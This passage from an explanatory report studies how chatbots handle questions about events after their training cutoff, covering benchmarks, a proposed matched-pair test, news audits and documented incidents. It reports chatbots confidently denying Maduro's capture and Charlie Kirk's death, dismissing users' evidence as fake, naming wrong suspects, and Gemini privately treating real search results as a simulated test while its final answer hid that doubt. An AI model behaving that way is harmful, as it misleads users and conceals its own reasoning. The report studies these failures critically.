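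Every question in the test is about something that really happened. A model that accepted every claim it was given would lose no points for it, so the test can't measure how often a model accepts false claims.

### False premises and stale answers in AbstentionBench

*AbstentionBench*, which keeps false-premise questions apart from "stale" ones about events after a model's training, combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions.

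Some of the stale questions come from FreshQA. The researchers compared its editions of 28 October and 18 December 2024, and decided that a model should abstain if the answer had changed in between. They applied the same labels to models with different cutoffs, so a label can be wrong for some of them. If an answer changed in March 2024, for example, both editions contain the new answer and the question is labelled "answerable", even for GPT-4o, whose cutoff was October 2023. If GPT-4o then admits that it doesn't know, its response is counted as needless caution.

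A small language model judges whether each reply is an abstention, and it agreed with human judges 88% of the time. Under its instructions, an approximate answer with a note about the training cutoff counts as an abstention if the correct answer may have changed, so a conditional answer would probably count too. FreshQA's own graders would give a conditional answer no credit when the question's premise is false.

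But the judge also counts corrections as abstentions. Its instructions give "Leopards don't have wings" as a suitable reply to "Do leopards with wings fly faster than birds?" By the same rule, "The minister has not resigned" would probably count as an abstention, even if she had resigned. The test therefore puts abstentions and denials in one category and plain answers in another.

The models did well only on questions whose answers nobody knows. Even Qwen 2.5 32B, which had the best average, struggled with questions that have false premises. On the FreshQA questions, models that gave more correct answers tended to abstain less often when they should have. But further training made one small Llama model abstain too often on stale questions.

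The researchers then compared two models with versions that other developers had trained to reason step by step before answering:

| Model | Average accuracy | Abstained when it should have |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78% | 66% |
| The same model with reasoning training | 81% | 46% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 75% | 71% |
| The same model with reasoning training | 80% | 43% |

Reasoning training made both models more accurate but reduced their abstention by 20 and 28 percentage points. These figures are averages over all kinds of questions, including maths problems with missing numbers, so the drop for questions about events after the cutoff could be larger or smaller.

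The reasoning models often expressed doubt in their intermediate steps but then gave a definite answer. For example, a model might consider that the minister may have resigned after its training ended, and then tell the user that she resigned over the budget.

This side effect may be avoidable. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 abstained almost as often as GPT-4o (66% versus 69%) and did better on two sets of false-premise questions. A system prompt describing when to abstain also helped both ordinary and reasoning models, with little increase in needless abstention. All of these models are old, and developers may have changed how they train newer ones.

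### Can a model check claims that are newer than its training?

In *RealFactBench*, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2025) asked seven models to fact-check about 6,000 claims, answering true, false or "Unknown". They compared the models' results on claims from before 2024 with those on claims from 2025.

| Model | Macro-F1, before 2024 | Macro-F1, 2025 | "Unknown", before 2024 | "Unknown", 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
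| GPT-4o | 70.07% | 48.74% | 7.53% | 29.00% |
| Moonshot-V1 | 68.62% | 51.62% | 6.87% | 13.50% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 72.91% | 64.36% | 5.59% | 9.00% |

The paper's text describes GPT-4o's drop from 70.07% to 48.74% as a drop in accuracy, but its table gives the scores as macro-F1, which CREPE also uses. On another measure, where random guessing scores 0 and perfect judgment scores 1, GPT-4o scored −0.022 on the 2025 claims. It answered "Unknown" almost four times as often as before but still gave a verdict on 71% of the claims, even though it was apparently no better than chance at judging them.

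Calling a false claim true is similar to a wrongful acceptance, and calling a true claim false is similar to a wrongful rejection. Macro-F1 combines the two errors. Suppose a test has 100 true claims and 100 false ones:

| Model (invented) | False claims accepted | True claims rejected | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credulous | 50 | 10 | 68.75% |
| Suspicious | 10 | 50 | 68.75% |

The suspicious model denies five times as much real news, but it has the same score.

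Yang and colleagues also describe four kinds of failure, but wrongful rejection isn't one of them:

- **False or outdated knowledge.** Moonshot-V1 attributed a quotation to Winston Churchill that the historical record contradicts.
- **Faulty reasoning.** Qwen-Plus oversimplified a calculation of survival rates in a pandemic.
- **Missing a detail in a complicated claim.** Llama 3.1 accepted a claim about the health benefits of diatomaceous earth, although it recognized that evidence for part of it was lacking.
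- **Misleading images.** Gemini 2.0 Flash believed in a rare purple lobster because of a manipulated picture.

Web search corrected 53% of GPT-4o's errors and 60% of Moonshot-V1's. To save money, the team used search only for claims the models had got wrong, so the result doesn't show how often search would turn a correct verdict into a wrong one.

Many of the claims came from fact-checking websites, which mostly examine claims that someone already doubts. In the 214,646 fact-checks collected for *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, 76.3% of the claims were rated false and 4.3% true. Most people who ask why a minister resigned probably read about it in ordinary news, so a model tuned to do well on fact-checked claims could be far too suspicious of their questions.

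### Can a model pretend that its training ended earlier?

Events after a model's training cutoff are hard to collect, and they can't be used to test newer models that were trained on them. Researchers could instead tell a model to ignore everything after some earlier date, then use well-documented events to test how it responds when it is supposed to be unaware of them.

*Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know* shows why this is unreliable. The researchers asked models for the date of an unexpected event and told them to use only information from before the event. They counted a correct date as a leak.

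| Model | Cutoff 1 day before the event | 14 days before | 30 days before |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 49.6% | 13.1% | 7.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.0% | 11.5% | 5.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0% | 41.8% | 40.5% |

According to the paper, the high rates in the one-day column suggest that models struggle most with events close to the cutoff. Some of these leaks could be lucky guesses, since a model could be correct just by naming the next day. Guessing is a much less likely explanation for Gemini's 40.5% at thirty days.

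The instruction "Use only information available before May 1, 2009" prevented more leaks than "Assume today is May 1, 2009", and both worked better when placed before the question than after it.

Training worked much better than prompting. Training a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on critiques that explained whether an answer used information from after the given date cut its average leak rate from 76.75% to 0.75%. But a wrong date, "I don't know" and "That has not happened" all count as successes, because none of them reveals the correct date, so the low leak rate doesn't show which of these answers the trained model gives.

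In this exercise, "That has not happened" can be the right answer, because the user has asked the model to speak from a time before the event. In ordinary use, the same answer could be wrong, because the present is later than the model's cutoff and the event may have happened since. Developers who train a model for such exercises should check that it doesn't start treating its own cutoff as the present.

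The paper's distinction between scheduled and completed events is also useful for testing. "Who won the October election?" and "Why did the minister resign in October?" should be in separate groups, because only the first is about a scheduled event.

### True and false claims about the same events

*A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* comes closer to a fair test because it uses true and false claims about the same recent events. The researchers began with 20 events from after October 2023, when GPT-4o-mini's training ended. They dropped 12 on recurring topics that the model's answers described as familiar, which left eight. They used GPT-4o to write 240 false claims about these events and took 40 true ones from news outlets and official sources.

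A "two-stage cutoff probe" checked whether the material was new to GPT-4o-mini. It asked about each claim in a separate conversation and identified the 108 false claims that the model reported having no basis to judge.

In the main experiment, GPT-4o-mini rated how believable each claim was from 1 to 7 while playing the part of a US adult. The researchers gave it one of several briefings beforehand. One described the persuasion strategies common in misinformation, such as appeals to fear and borrowed authority. Another contained a reminder that persuasive wording doesn't make a claim false. They measured how much higher the model rated true claims than false ones:

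| Briefing | Average gap between true and false claims |
|---|---|
| None | 0.77 |
| Question whether the claim is accurate | 0.77 |
| Reminder only | 1.00 |
| Persuasion strategies only | 1.61 |
| Persuasion strategies and reminder | 2.06 |

The combined briefing raised the average rating of true claims from 4.03 to 4.69 and lowered the average for false claims from 3.25 to 2.63.

Without a briefing, the model rated the 108 false claims it had no basis to judge only 0.28 lower on average than the true claims. That puts their average at about 3.75, compared with 4.03 for the true claims. Both are close to the middle of the scale, as one would expect from a model that has no information about either.

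The gap for these claims grew to 1.66 with the combined briefing, although the briefing contained no news. The model probably learned to tell true claims from false ones by their wording, since GPT-4o wrote all the false claims and the true ones came from news and official sources. Wording wouldn't help with a question like "Why did the minister resign?", because a user who has heard a rumour asks it in the same words as one who has read an accurate report.

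Gemini 2.5 Flash reacted differently. When the researchers described the persuasion strategies without the reminder, its average rating of true claims fell from 5.26 to 4.82, but its average rating of false claims did not fall. With the reminder, it rated true claims higher and false claims lower than it did without any briefing. A developer who tells a model to watch for misinformation could therefore make it doubt real news, though adding the one-sentence reminder may prevent this.

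This is weaker evidence about events after the cutoff than it seems, because Gemini 2.5 Flash may have known about some of the events. Google gives its cutoff as January 2025. The researchers checked for each model which false claims it had no basis to judge, but they compared those claims with the same 40 true claims for both models.

Another experiment in the study used 2,000 false claims and no true ones. Every briefing made the model believe the claims less. The researchers point out that this shows only that the model believed less, not that it had become better at telling true claims from false ones.

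The ratings also can't show whether a model would decline to answer, invent details or deny the event. A rating of 4 might mean "I can't tell", but an average of 4 could come from a mixture of confident 1s and 7s. The model was also judging what a particular kind of person would believe, which may differ from what it would tell a user.

### What a matched-pair test would look like

None of these experiments matches each real event with an equally plausible invented one and then asks the model about both. Researchers could run such a test as follows:

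1. They choose unscheduled events that happened after the cutoff of every model in the test, such as the transport minister's resignation in October 2026.
2. For each real event, they invent a twin of the same kind, such as the health minister's resignation that month, and check that it didn't happen.
3. They write the same question about both: "Why did the transport minister resign in October 2026?" and "Why did the health minister resign in October 2026?"
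4. They put each question to the model in a separate conversation with web search switched off, and repeat it several times.
5. They sort the replies into plain answers, conditional answers, flags and rejections.
6. They report how often the model answers plainly about invented events (wrongful acceptance) and how often it rejects real ones (wrongful rejection).

The invented event in each pair needs to be as plausible as the real one. In the experiment by Sieker and colleagues, GPT-4o rejected implausible events more often than plausible ones, so implausible inventions would make a model look better at detecting false events than it is. To check the pairs, the researchers could ask people who haven't followed the news to guess which event in each pair is real. If they are right about half the time, the pairs are well matched.

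Real news is often stranger than what a researcher would invent. The test should therefore include surprising real events, each paired with an equally surprising invented one. Otherwise, a model that rejects whatever sounds odd would score too high.

If the pairs are well matched and the model knows nothing about either event, it should give each kind of reply equally often to real and invented events. It can then reduce one error without increasing the other only by answering conditionally or flagging the premise more often. The table shows this for four hypothetical models. The last column assumes that 90% of users' premises are true, as in the decision analysis.

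| Model | Conditional answers and flags | Wrongful acceptance | Wrongful rejection | Errors about the premise per 100 users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventor | 10% | 90% | 0% | 9 |
| Denier | 10% | 0% | 90% | 81 |
| Guesser | 10% | 45% | 45% | 45 |
| Careful model | 95% | 3% | 2% | About 2 |

The inventor, the denier and the guesser would all average a 45% error rate in a test with equal numbers of real and invented events. But the denier would mislead nine times as many users about the premise as the inventor would. The test should therefore report the two error rates separately, so that developers can weigh them by how often users' premises are true and how much harm each error does.

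The inventor still isn't a good model, because the reasons it gives for real events are guesses, so the researchers should also record how often those reasons are correct. The low scores in *LLMLagBench* suggest that few would be correct.

Researchers should report a model's rejection rates for real and invented events separately, because a difference can reveal a flaw in the test. If a model rejects 60% of the invented events but only 20% of their real counterparts, either it has some information about the real events or the invented ones are detectably less plausible.

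They would also need many different events. With 100 pairs, a measured error rate of 5% could easily be off by 4 percentage points in either direction. With 1,000 pairs, the margin is a little over 1 point. Writing many questions about a few events helps much less, because a model may react the same way to every question about an event. The 280 claims in the misinformation study concerned only eight events.

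Each question should give the date of the event, because the health minister might really resign a month later. The researchers would still have to write new pairs for each generation of models, since the real events will soon be in the training data.

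## Reported cases of chatbots denying real news

Until someone runs a matched-pair test, the best evidence of chatbots denying real events comes from users and journalists who asked about breaking news and published the replies. Three well-documented cases from late 2025 and early 2026 concern the capture of Venezuela's president, the killing of an American activist, and a researcher's argument with a Google model about what year it was.

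### One question about Maduro, put to four services

Early on 3 January 2026, US forces attacked Venezuela and captured its president, Nicolás Maduro. Garcia Cano and Toropin (2026) reported the strike and the US announcement of the capture for the Associated Press, in a story stamped 8:35 a.m. Eastern. A little before 9 a.m., the magazine Wired asked four services, "Why did the U.S. invade Venezuela and capture its leader Nicolás Maduro?" It used the free default versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini because most people use those. The fourth service was Perplexity, a search service that advertises "real-time answers".

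The question assumes both an invasion and a capture. The word "invade" was open to dispute. One commenter on Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro*, which quotes Wired's results at length, argued that an attack without tanks on the ground isn't an invasion. A chatbot could have questioned that word and still confirmed the capture.

ChatGPT denied both. It replied, "That didn't happen," and said Maduro was still in power. It described recent tensions between the two countries and suggested that the user had mistaken them for an invasion, perhaps because of "sensational headlines" or "social media misinformation". Perplexity replied that the premise was "not supported by credible reporting or official records" and that Maduro remained president "as of late 2025". It attributed contrary claims to misinformation or hypothetical scenarios.

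The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, whom Wired had asked for comment, writes in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news* that neither Claude nor Gemini mishandled the news. He doesn't quote their replies, so his account doesn't show whether they searched at once or first told the user that they had no record of the event.

Reports differ on how long the problem lasted. It was gone when Marcus tried ChatGPT a couple of hours later, and Slashdot commenters got current answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot that afternoon. But *La IA falla con Venezuela* (2026), an article in the Spanish newspaper Levante-EMV, describes denials that lasted most of the day. When users showed ChatGPT screenshots of the news, it replied that the screenshots were fake or that the stories were rumours. According to the article, the answers were correct about 24 hours later. Republic World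 (2026) put the same questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Grok, and reported on 5 January that most had answered accurately.

These reports could all be accurate, because ChatGPT may have searched the web for some users and not for others. The problem may also have lasted much longer. *Arguing with a gaslighting chatbot* (2026), an April post on the blog In That Howling Infinite, presents a conversation in which ChatGPT was still disputing the capture three months later. The transcript is the blogger's own, so it is weaker evidence than Wired's test.

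### Posts that said Charlie Kirk was alive

A gunman killed the conservative activist Charlie Kirk at Utah Valley University on 10 September 2025. Videos of the shooting spread on X, where users could tag Perplexity or Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, in a post and get a public reply.

Engadget's *Grok claimed the Charlie Kirk assassination video was a 'meme edit'* describes an early exchange in which a user asked Grok whether Kirk could have survived. The user assumed Kirk had been shot but left open whether he had died. Grok replied that he "survives this one easily". When another user objected that Kirk had been shot in the neck, Grok still said the video was an edited joke.

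Grok kept denying Kirk's death after officials confirmed it. CBS News found a dozen posts in which Grok described Kirk as alive on the day after the shooting. According to Futurism, Grok at one point acknowledged that official statements confirmed the death, then claimed that "no credible reports confirm his death". Primetimer quoted a reply in which Grok also denied that the FBI was involved.

Perplexity's account made the same mistake. *After Kirk Assassination, AI ‘Fact Checks’ Spread False Claims* (2025), by NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, quotes an 11 September reply in which the account wrote that a tweet seemed to contain misinformation because Kirk was "still alive". CBS News reports that the account also called the shooting a "hypothetical scenario" and suggested that a White House statement about his death was fabricated.

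Perplexity's account gave one of these replies after a user asked it to explain how gun reform could have saved Kirk's life, according to a report by the news site Mashable, reposted by CCStartup. The request assumed his death, much as Wired's question assumed Maduro's capture. The report calls the reply a reversal, which implies that the account had accepted the death earlier.

Mashable's report is the only source for this detail. NewsGuard quotes the denial but not the user's request, and the reply is no longer online. Still, the complaint about a misinformed tweet is consistent with the premise having come from someone's post. Perplexity told CBS News that the account lacked improvements the company had made to its technology, and has since removed the account from X.

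ChatGPT made both kinds of error in a single conversation with the columnist Ruthie Blum, in *Beware of feel-good fake and AI bloopers*:

1. Blum asked for four false stories that had spread after Kirk's murder and that someone had later debunked. ChatGPT supplied four.
2. She didn't recognize them and asked whether they were real. ChatGPT replied that it had made them up as illustrations, since Kirk "has not, in fact, been assassinated".
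3. She told it that he had been killed on 10 September. ChatGPT apologized and replied that major outlets had widely reported his death.

ChatGPT first answered as if it accepted the premise, then rejected it, then accepted it again after Blum objected. It may have searched the web before the last reply, or it may have just agreed with her. If it just agreed with her, its remark about major outlets had no more basis than its earlier denial.

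### Gemini 3 and the year 2025

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, tried Google's Gemini 3 the day before its release on 18 November 2025. When he told the model that it was 2025, it rejected this and accused him of trying to trick it. He showed it news articles, images and Google search results, but it replied that they were AI-generated and pointed to small details in the thumbnails as "dead giveaways".

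Karpathy then noticed he had left the Google Search tool off. Once he turned it on, the model found that he was right and said it was suffering from "temporal shock", according to BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued*. Karpathy thought he might have been using an earlier version with an outdated system prompt. Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’* (2025) mentions other users who had struggled to convince language models of facts such as who held political office.

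Later accounts suggest that an old system prompt wasn't the whole problem. Alice Blair, who writes a newsletter about AI, asked Gemini 3 to edit an issue. The system prompt gave the date as 18 November 2025. In its reasoning text, the model treated this date as in the future and her newsletter as fiction. Its reply gave ordinary editing suggestions and didn't mention either belief.

In February 2026 another user asked Gemini who led the US Department of War. The model searched, found pages dated 2026, and wrote in its reasoning that they looked like "alternate reality or satire". It still gave the correct answer, Pete Hegseth. When the same user asked about an episode of Kirk's show, the model wrote in its reasoning that the search results were "almost certainly simulated" and part of a test. The user said Gemini nearly always reached a reasonable answer in the end.

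Karpathy's model changed its answer once it could search, but in these later cases the model's reasoning still treated the search results as fiction. This fits van Adrichem and colleagues' finding that a date in the prompt has a much larger effect on the year a model gives than on the year its verb tenses imply. A user who sees only the final answer could not tell that the reasoning contained doubts about the date.

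### What the denials added to ignorance

If ChatGPT had no information about 3 January, it could not have known that Maduro was still in power. But the replies to Wired did more than deny the event.

| Claim in a reply to Wired | What a chatbot without news from 3 January could support |
|---|---|
| Maduro is still in power | He was in power when its information ended |
| Credible reporting does not support the premise | It has found no such reporting |
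| The user is confused by headlines or misinformation | Nothing, since the user hadn't mentioned a source |
| The two countries have had recent tensions | The whole claim |

Claiming that there is no credible reporting applies the closed-world assumption to journalism, because it treats reports the chatbot hasn't found as nonexistent. A chatbot that has found no report can truthfully say so, but Perplexity claimed that there was no credible reporting at all, when the Associated Press had already published its story. Grok made a similar claim about Kirk the day after he died. Such a claim is more persuasive than a bare "no" because a user may think the chatbot has checked.

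If ChatGPT invents an explanation for the user's supposed mistake, such as misleading headlines, it can also use that explanation to dismiss the next headline the user shows it. Levante-EMV's account of the rejected screenshots fits this pattern, as does Karpathy's experience with the news articles.

Bayes' rule shows what a chatbot loses by treating all evidence as fake. The odds that an event happened should be multiplied by this ratio:

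chance of seeing this evidence if the event happened / chance of seeing it if the event did not happen

Suppose, using invented figures, that the odds of a capture are 1 to 4, a probability of 0.20. The user pastes in a news agency's report, which 95% of users could do if the event were real and 5% could do if it were not. The likelihood ratio is 95/5, or 19, so the odds rise to 19 to 4, a probability of about 0.83. But if a chatbot assumes that a fake report is as easy to come by as a real one, the ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 0.20 however many reports the user supplies.

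Some suspicion is reasonable, because fakes circulate. After Kirk's death, a Utah sheriff's office reposted a photo of the suspect that it later described as apparently AI-enhanced, according to CBS News. Conspiracy theorists also claimed that the video of the shooting was AI-generated, but Hany Farid, who studies digital forgeries, analysed several of the videos and found no sign of manipulation. NewsGuard uses the term "liar's dividend" for how convincing fakes make it easier to dismiss authentic footage. Grok dismissed the real video as satire.

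### Two better replies to the Maduro question

The obvious remedy was to search the news before replying. If that was impossible or found nothing, ChatGPT could have given a conditional answer:

> "I haven't been able to check today's news, and my training data ends before January 2026, so I can't confirm this. If the US has captured Maduro, the background probably includes the American criminal charges against him and the recent tensions between the two countries. Today's news reports should give the government's stated reasons."

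Most of this background comes from ChatGPT's actual reply. ChatGPT mentioned charges and tensions to explain why the user might be confused, although they also made a capture less surprising. The conditional answer uses the same facts to help with the user's question.

ChatGPT could also have flagged the premise without answering:

> "I can't tell whether the US has invaded Venezuela or captured Maduro. My training data ends before January 2026, and I haven't been able to check the news. The Associated Press or another news agency will have the latest."

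Replying that they didn't know about recent events would have been less helpful than the conditional answer, but it would have kept the chatbots from making the error that Wired reported. One Slashdot commenter wrote that nobody would have complained about such a reply.

### Was the news too strange to accept?

Another commenter on Slashdot defended the chatbots, writing that someone at the turn of the century wouldn't believe you if you described the day's events. ChatGPT's denial would also have been correct on any earlier day, so a model that accepted the question's premise in December would have been wrong.

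But far more people ask why an event happened when it really has happened. Suppose that for every shocking event that occurs, there are 50 that never do. If rumours or jokes lead 1,000 people to ask about each of those 50, and 100,000 people ask about the real one, then 50,000 questions have false premises and 100,000 have true ones, so two thirds of the users are right. Given the values used in the decision analysis above, a model should give a conditional answer at that probability of 0.67.

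Whether rejecting the premise is the best reply depends on how often people ask about things that never happened, which nobody seems to have measured. It would be the best reply only if questions with false premises outnumbered those with true ones by more than six to one. Even then, the chatbot would have no basis for explaining where the user had gone wrong.

The commenter's argument is stronger against a plain answer, because a chatbot that accepted every astonishing premise would help spread hoaxes. While Grok was denying Kirk's death, it was also naming the wrong suspects, and CBS News found ten such posts. In one, Grok identified Michael Mallinson as the suspect and cited CNN, *The New York Times* and Fox News. NewsGuard found that none of them had reported this. Mallinson, a 77-year-old retired banker, was in Toronto at the time. Making Grok less willing to contradict users would not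 have prevented this mistake and might have encouraged more like it.

### Why the chatbots denied the news instead of flagging it

**Missing or unsuccessful search** is the best-supported explanation for why the chatbots lacked the news. In Karpathy's case, the model changed its reply when he turned search on. ChatGPT's quick recovery on 3 January also suggests a cause outside the weights, because OpenAI could hardly have retrained the model in a few hours. Levante-EMV suggests that the free version of ChatGPT may skip searches to save time, but cites no evidence. Marcus infers from the speed of the change that OpenAI's staff corrected the answer by hand. The service might also have started searching for the topic automatically as reports multiplied.

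Perplexity is harder to explain this way because search is its main business. Its phrase "as of late 2025" suggests that it relied on pages from a few days or weeks earlier, but this too is a guess.

A failed search also doesn't explain why a chatbot would deny an event instead of flagging the premise. Marcus argues that pure language models lack "stable, revisable world models" and depend on unreliable additions such as search. This alone doesn't explain the denial, since Claude and Gemini are also built on language models and, by his account, answered the Maduro question adequately.

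**Training models to object to false premises** could explain the denials, since a model that Hu and colleagues trained this way began to object to ordinary questions too. ChatGPT's reply about a "mix-up" resembles an answer that a grader would want if the premise were false. But no published evidence shows that such training caused the replies about Maduro or Kirk. Levante-EMV states that developers have built in rules for doubting sensitive political news, but gives no source.

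**A tendency to guess rather than decline to answer** is a broader explanation. When Gemini 3 Pro failed to give the right answer on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge by the company Artificial Analysis, it gave a wrong answer in 88% of cases and declined to answer in the rest. The figure for Claude 4.5 Haiku was 26%. A model that rarely declines to answer must either confirm a premise or deny it. However, a high rate of wrong answers on such a test doesn't predict which it will do, and Gemini passed Wired's test.

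There is direct evidence of **suspicion of being tested** only for Gemini 3, whose reasoning text mentions tests and simulated results. Blair also asked the model to estimate the chance that it was being evaluated during a casual coding task, and its estimates ranged from 10% to 65%. She speculates that Google trained it too heavily on evaluations. Someone else speculated that the cause was training against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads. The suspicion didn't usually lead to a denial, since Gemini named the right secretary and edited Blair's newsletter normally.

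Misleading posts may have contributed to the Kirk case. S. Shyam Sundar, who directs a centre for responsible AI at Penn State University, told CBS News that a chatbot may pick up doubts about a death if enough people express them online. If the posts Grok drew on changed, that might explain why it confirmed the death and then denied it again. But Sundar was describing how such systems generally work and had not examined the text that Grok used.

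These causes could also combine. A chatbot might have no training data about the event, skip the search, and then correct the user as it had learned to correct mistaken users. To test this, researchers would need to ask the same model the same question with search on and off, and with different system prompts.

### Why the cases give no error rate

In these cases, widely used chatbots denied major events that news organizations had already reported. Similar services can respond differently at the same hour, and the same service can change its answer within a day. We can't estimate from these cases how often chatbots deny real news.

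Wired's finding that two of four services denied the news comes from one question asked on one morning. CBS News found a dozen false posts by Grok but didn't report how many posts Grok wrote about Kirk that day. A dozen would be 12% of 100 posts but about 0.01% of 100,000. People are also much more likely to share a bizarre denial than an accurate answer.

Counting press reports would overstate the number of cases, because many of them describe the same replies. The Star's *False AI 'fact-checks' stir online chaos after Kirk assassination* is a story from the news agency AFP, and its account of the Perplexity post comes from NewsGuard. OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread Misinformation After Charlie Kirk Assassination* (2025), an entry in a monitor of AI incidents, lists a Yahoo article with the same headline. All three concern the same post.

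After Google's AI summary wrongly identified someone as a person of interest in the shooting, a company spokesperson told CBS News that the "vast majority" of queries on the topic got accurate responses, but gave no figure.

The reports also lack the invented events that a matched-pair test would include. A chatbot that accepted the premise of every question would have passed Wired's test, but it would also have explained false events, such as the US capturing the president of Brazil, if asked about them.

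## Audits of chatbots that can search the web

The services that denied Maduro's capture and Kirk's death could all search the web, but a search changes the answer only if several steps succeed.

### From a premise to a checked answer

Suppose a user asks in November 2026, "Why did the minister resign?", and the chatbot has search switched on. A checked answer takes four steps:

1. The model notices that the resignation may be more recent than its training data.
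2. The model, or other software in the service, decides to search.
3. The search finds pages from after the supposed resignation.
4. The model reads those pages correctly, including their dates, and bases its answer on them.

If each of the four steps succeeds 95% of the time (an invented figure) and failures are independent, all four succeed about 81% of the time.

A model can fail to search because the question doesn't conflict with anything it learned in training. Tom's Guide's *Think your AI chatbot is up to date?*, a small informal check from September 2026, asked three chatbots five questions. Claude named the iPhone 17 series as Apple's newest, although it had search enabled and Apple had already announced the iPhone 18 Pro. The question "What is the newest iPhone?" contains no such conflict, unlike the minister question, which gives a model good reason to search if it learned in training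 that she was the minister.

The decision analysis above gives an estimate of how much a search is worth. When the premise had a 0.82 probability of being true, the best reply without a search was a conditional answer, with an expected loss of 1.18. A search that always established whether the premise was true would reduce this loss to zero, so it would be worthwhile if the user's loss from the delay were less than 1.18 on the same scale.

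### Why a chatbot may not search

The Tow Center, a journalism research centre at Columbia University, examined the Maduro denials in Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026). Wired had blamed the training cutoff, which was September 2024 for the version of ChatGPT it used, and called the wrong answers "expected behavior". The Tow Center asked ChatGPT Wired's question again on 5 January, two days after the attack. ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly.

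The Tow Center concluded that the service is inconsistent about when it searches. Searching takes time and computing power, and chatbots don't do it for every question. Routing software uses the question and its context to determine whether to search. The companies don't disclose how this works, and it probably changes often.

The retest doesn't prove that ChatGPT skipped the search on 3 January. It could have searched that morning and found only older pages, whereas two days later the news was widely reported.

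Perplexity spokesperson Jesse Dwyer gave Wired another explanation, saying the service had flagged the question as "likely fraud". According to Columbia Journalism Review, something about the wording or context led the service to use less computing power on the question, so the answer may have come from stale data. If a strange premise can trigger such a flag, the service may do less checking on questions that especially need it.

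The Tow Center calls Perplexity's reply "technically accurate" because it described Maduro as president "as of late 2025". This is too generous, because the rest of the reply was undated, including the claim that the US had not apprehended him. The Tow Center argues more convincingly that failing to search on a plain news question is a "product defect" if the company advertises real-time search.

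### Fifteen false stories and six chatbots

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes an experiment the American public radio network ran with NewsGuard, which supplied 15 false narratives that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. The researchers wrote two questions about each narrative, a neutral one such as "Did this happen?" and a leading one that assumed the story was true.

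In mid-July 2026, NewsGuard put all 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, all with web access. NPR entered them into Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and the Russian search engine Yandex, and collected the AI-written summaries that appeared above the results on the first three.

One narrative concerned a historic Ukrainian monastery that Russia had shelled in June. Pro-Kremlin outlets blamed Ukraine, so the leading question was why Ukraine had bombed it. All six chatbots and Google's AI Overview challenged the premise.

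NPR counted a reply as a debunk if it met three conditions:

- It began with a correct yes or no, or with a direct challenge to the premise.
- It accurately analysed the premise or its sources at some point.
- It reached the right conclusion.

A reply that met none of these was a complete failure, and one that met some was "muddled". On average, the chatbots debunked the stories in about three quarters of replies (roughly 135 of 180).

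For the comparison with search engines, NPR counted an AI reply as a failure only if it didn't challenge the story at all. A page of search results failed if its only relevant links repeated the falsehood uncritically. By this standard, the chatbots failed less often than the search engines, and the AI summaries failed more often than the search engines. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, Bing's failed to debunk most of them, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between. Bing showed a summary for fewer than half of the questions, so its result is based on at most 14 replies.

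The standard is lenient toward search engines, since one good link is enough even if the user never clicks it. It is also lenient toward chatbots that put their caveats late in an answer. When asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the claim to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never reported it. The story came from a video impersonating the magazine. Meta AI didn't mention that it had found no official confirmation until its sixth paragraph, and it repeated this at the end. A conditional answer has the same problem when it gives the explanation before the "if".

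Google objected that such queries are rare and that many of the "failed" replies contained useful context and links. The rarity of these queries is a good reason not to treat three quarters as the accuracy an ordinary user can expect.

### Fewer refusals in NewsGuard's audits

NewsGuard also audits chatbots regularly and describes its method in the *AI False Claims Monitor*. Each edition tests ten false claims that are spreading online. Analysts ask every chatbot about each claim in three ways: a neutral question, a leading prompt that assumes the claim is true and asks for more details, and a "malign actor" prompt that tries to get the chatbot to produce misinformation.

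The auditors sort replies into debunks, non-responses and misinformation. A reply such as "I do not have enough context to make a judgment" counts as a non-response. A reply that repeats the false claim with only a warning to be careful counts as misinformation.

| Edition | Repeated the false claim | Non-response | Debunk |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 30% | 29% | 41% |
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
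| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% |
| January 2026 | More than 28% | Not on the public page | Not on the public page |

The July 2024 figures come from counts in MediaPost's *NewsGuard Launches Monitor To Measure AI-Powered Misinformation*. The headline of NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) compares August 2025 with August 2024. From July 2024 to August 2025, the increase is only five percentage points. The rate also fell from 28% to 20% and then rose to 35% within three months of 2025, according to the same report and NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025).

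Swings like these are unsurprising when each edition covers only ten claims. They also depend on the news. NewsGuard's *June 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) attributes that month's high rate to a surge of breaking stories, including the outbreak of war between Israel and Iran. The latest public rate is in NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026). NewsGuard tested eleven chatbots again in May, but the public page for its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — May 2026* (2026) gives no rates.

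The fall in non-responses is much clearer. NewsGuard attributes it to web search, which gave chatbots material to answer questions when they would previously have cited their training cutoffs or declined to comment. This is plausible, but the developers also changed their models that year, and the audits don't separate the two causes.

Between August 2024 and August 2025, non-responses fell by 31 percentage points, while debunks rose by 14 points and repeated falsehoods by 17. Whether this was an improvement depends on how bad each outcome is. NewsGuard's (2025) broader fail rate, which also counts non-responses as failures, fell from 49% to 35%. But under the invented penalties in the decision analysis, 10 for repeating a falsehood and 1 for flagging it, the average penalty rose from 2.11 to 3.5.

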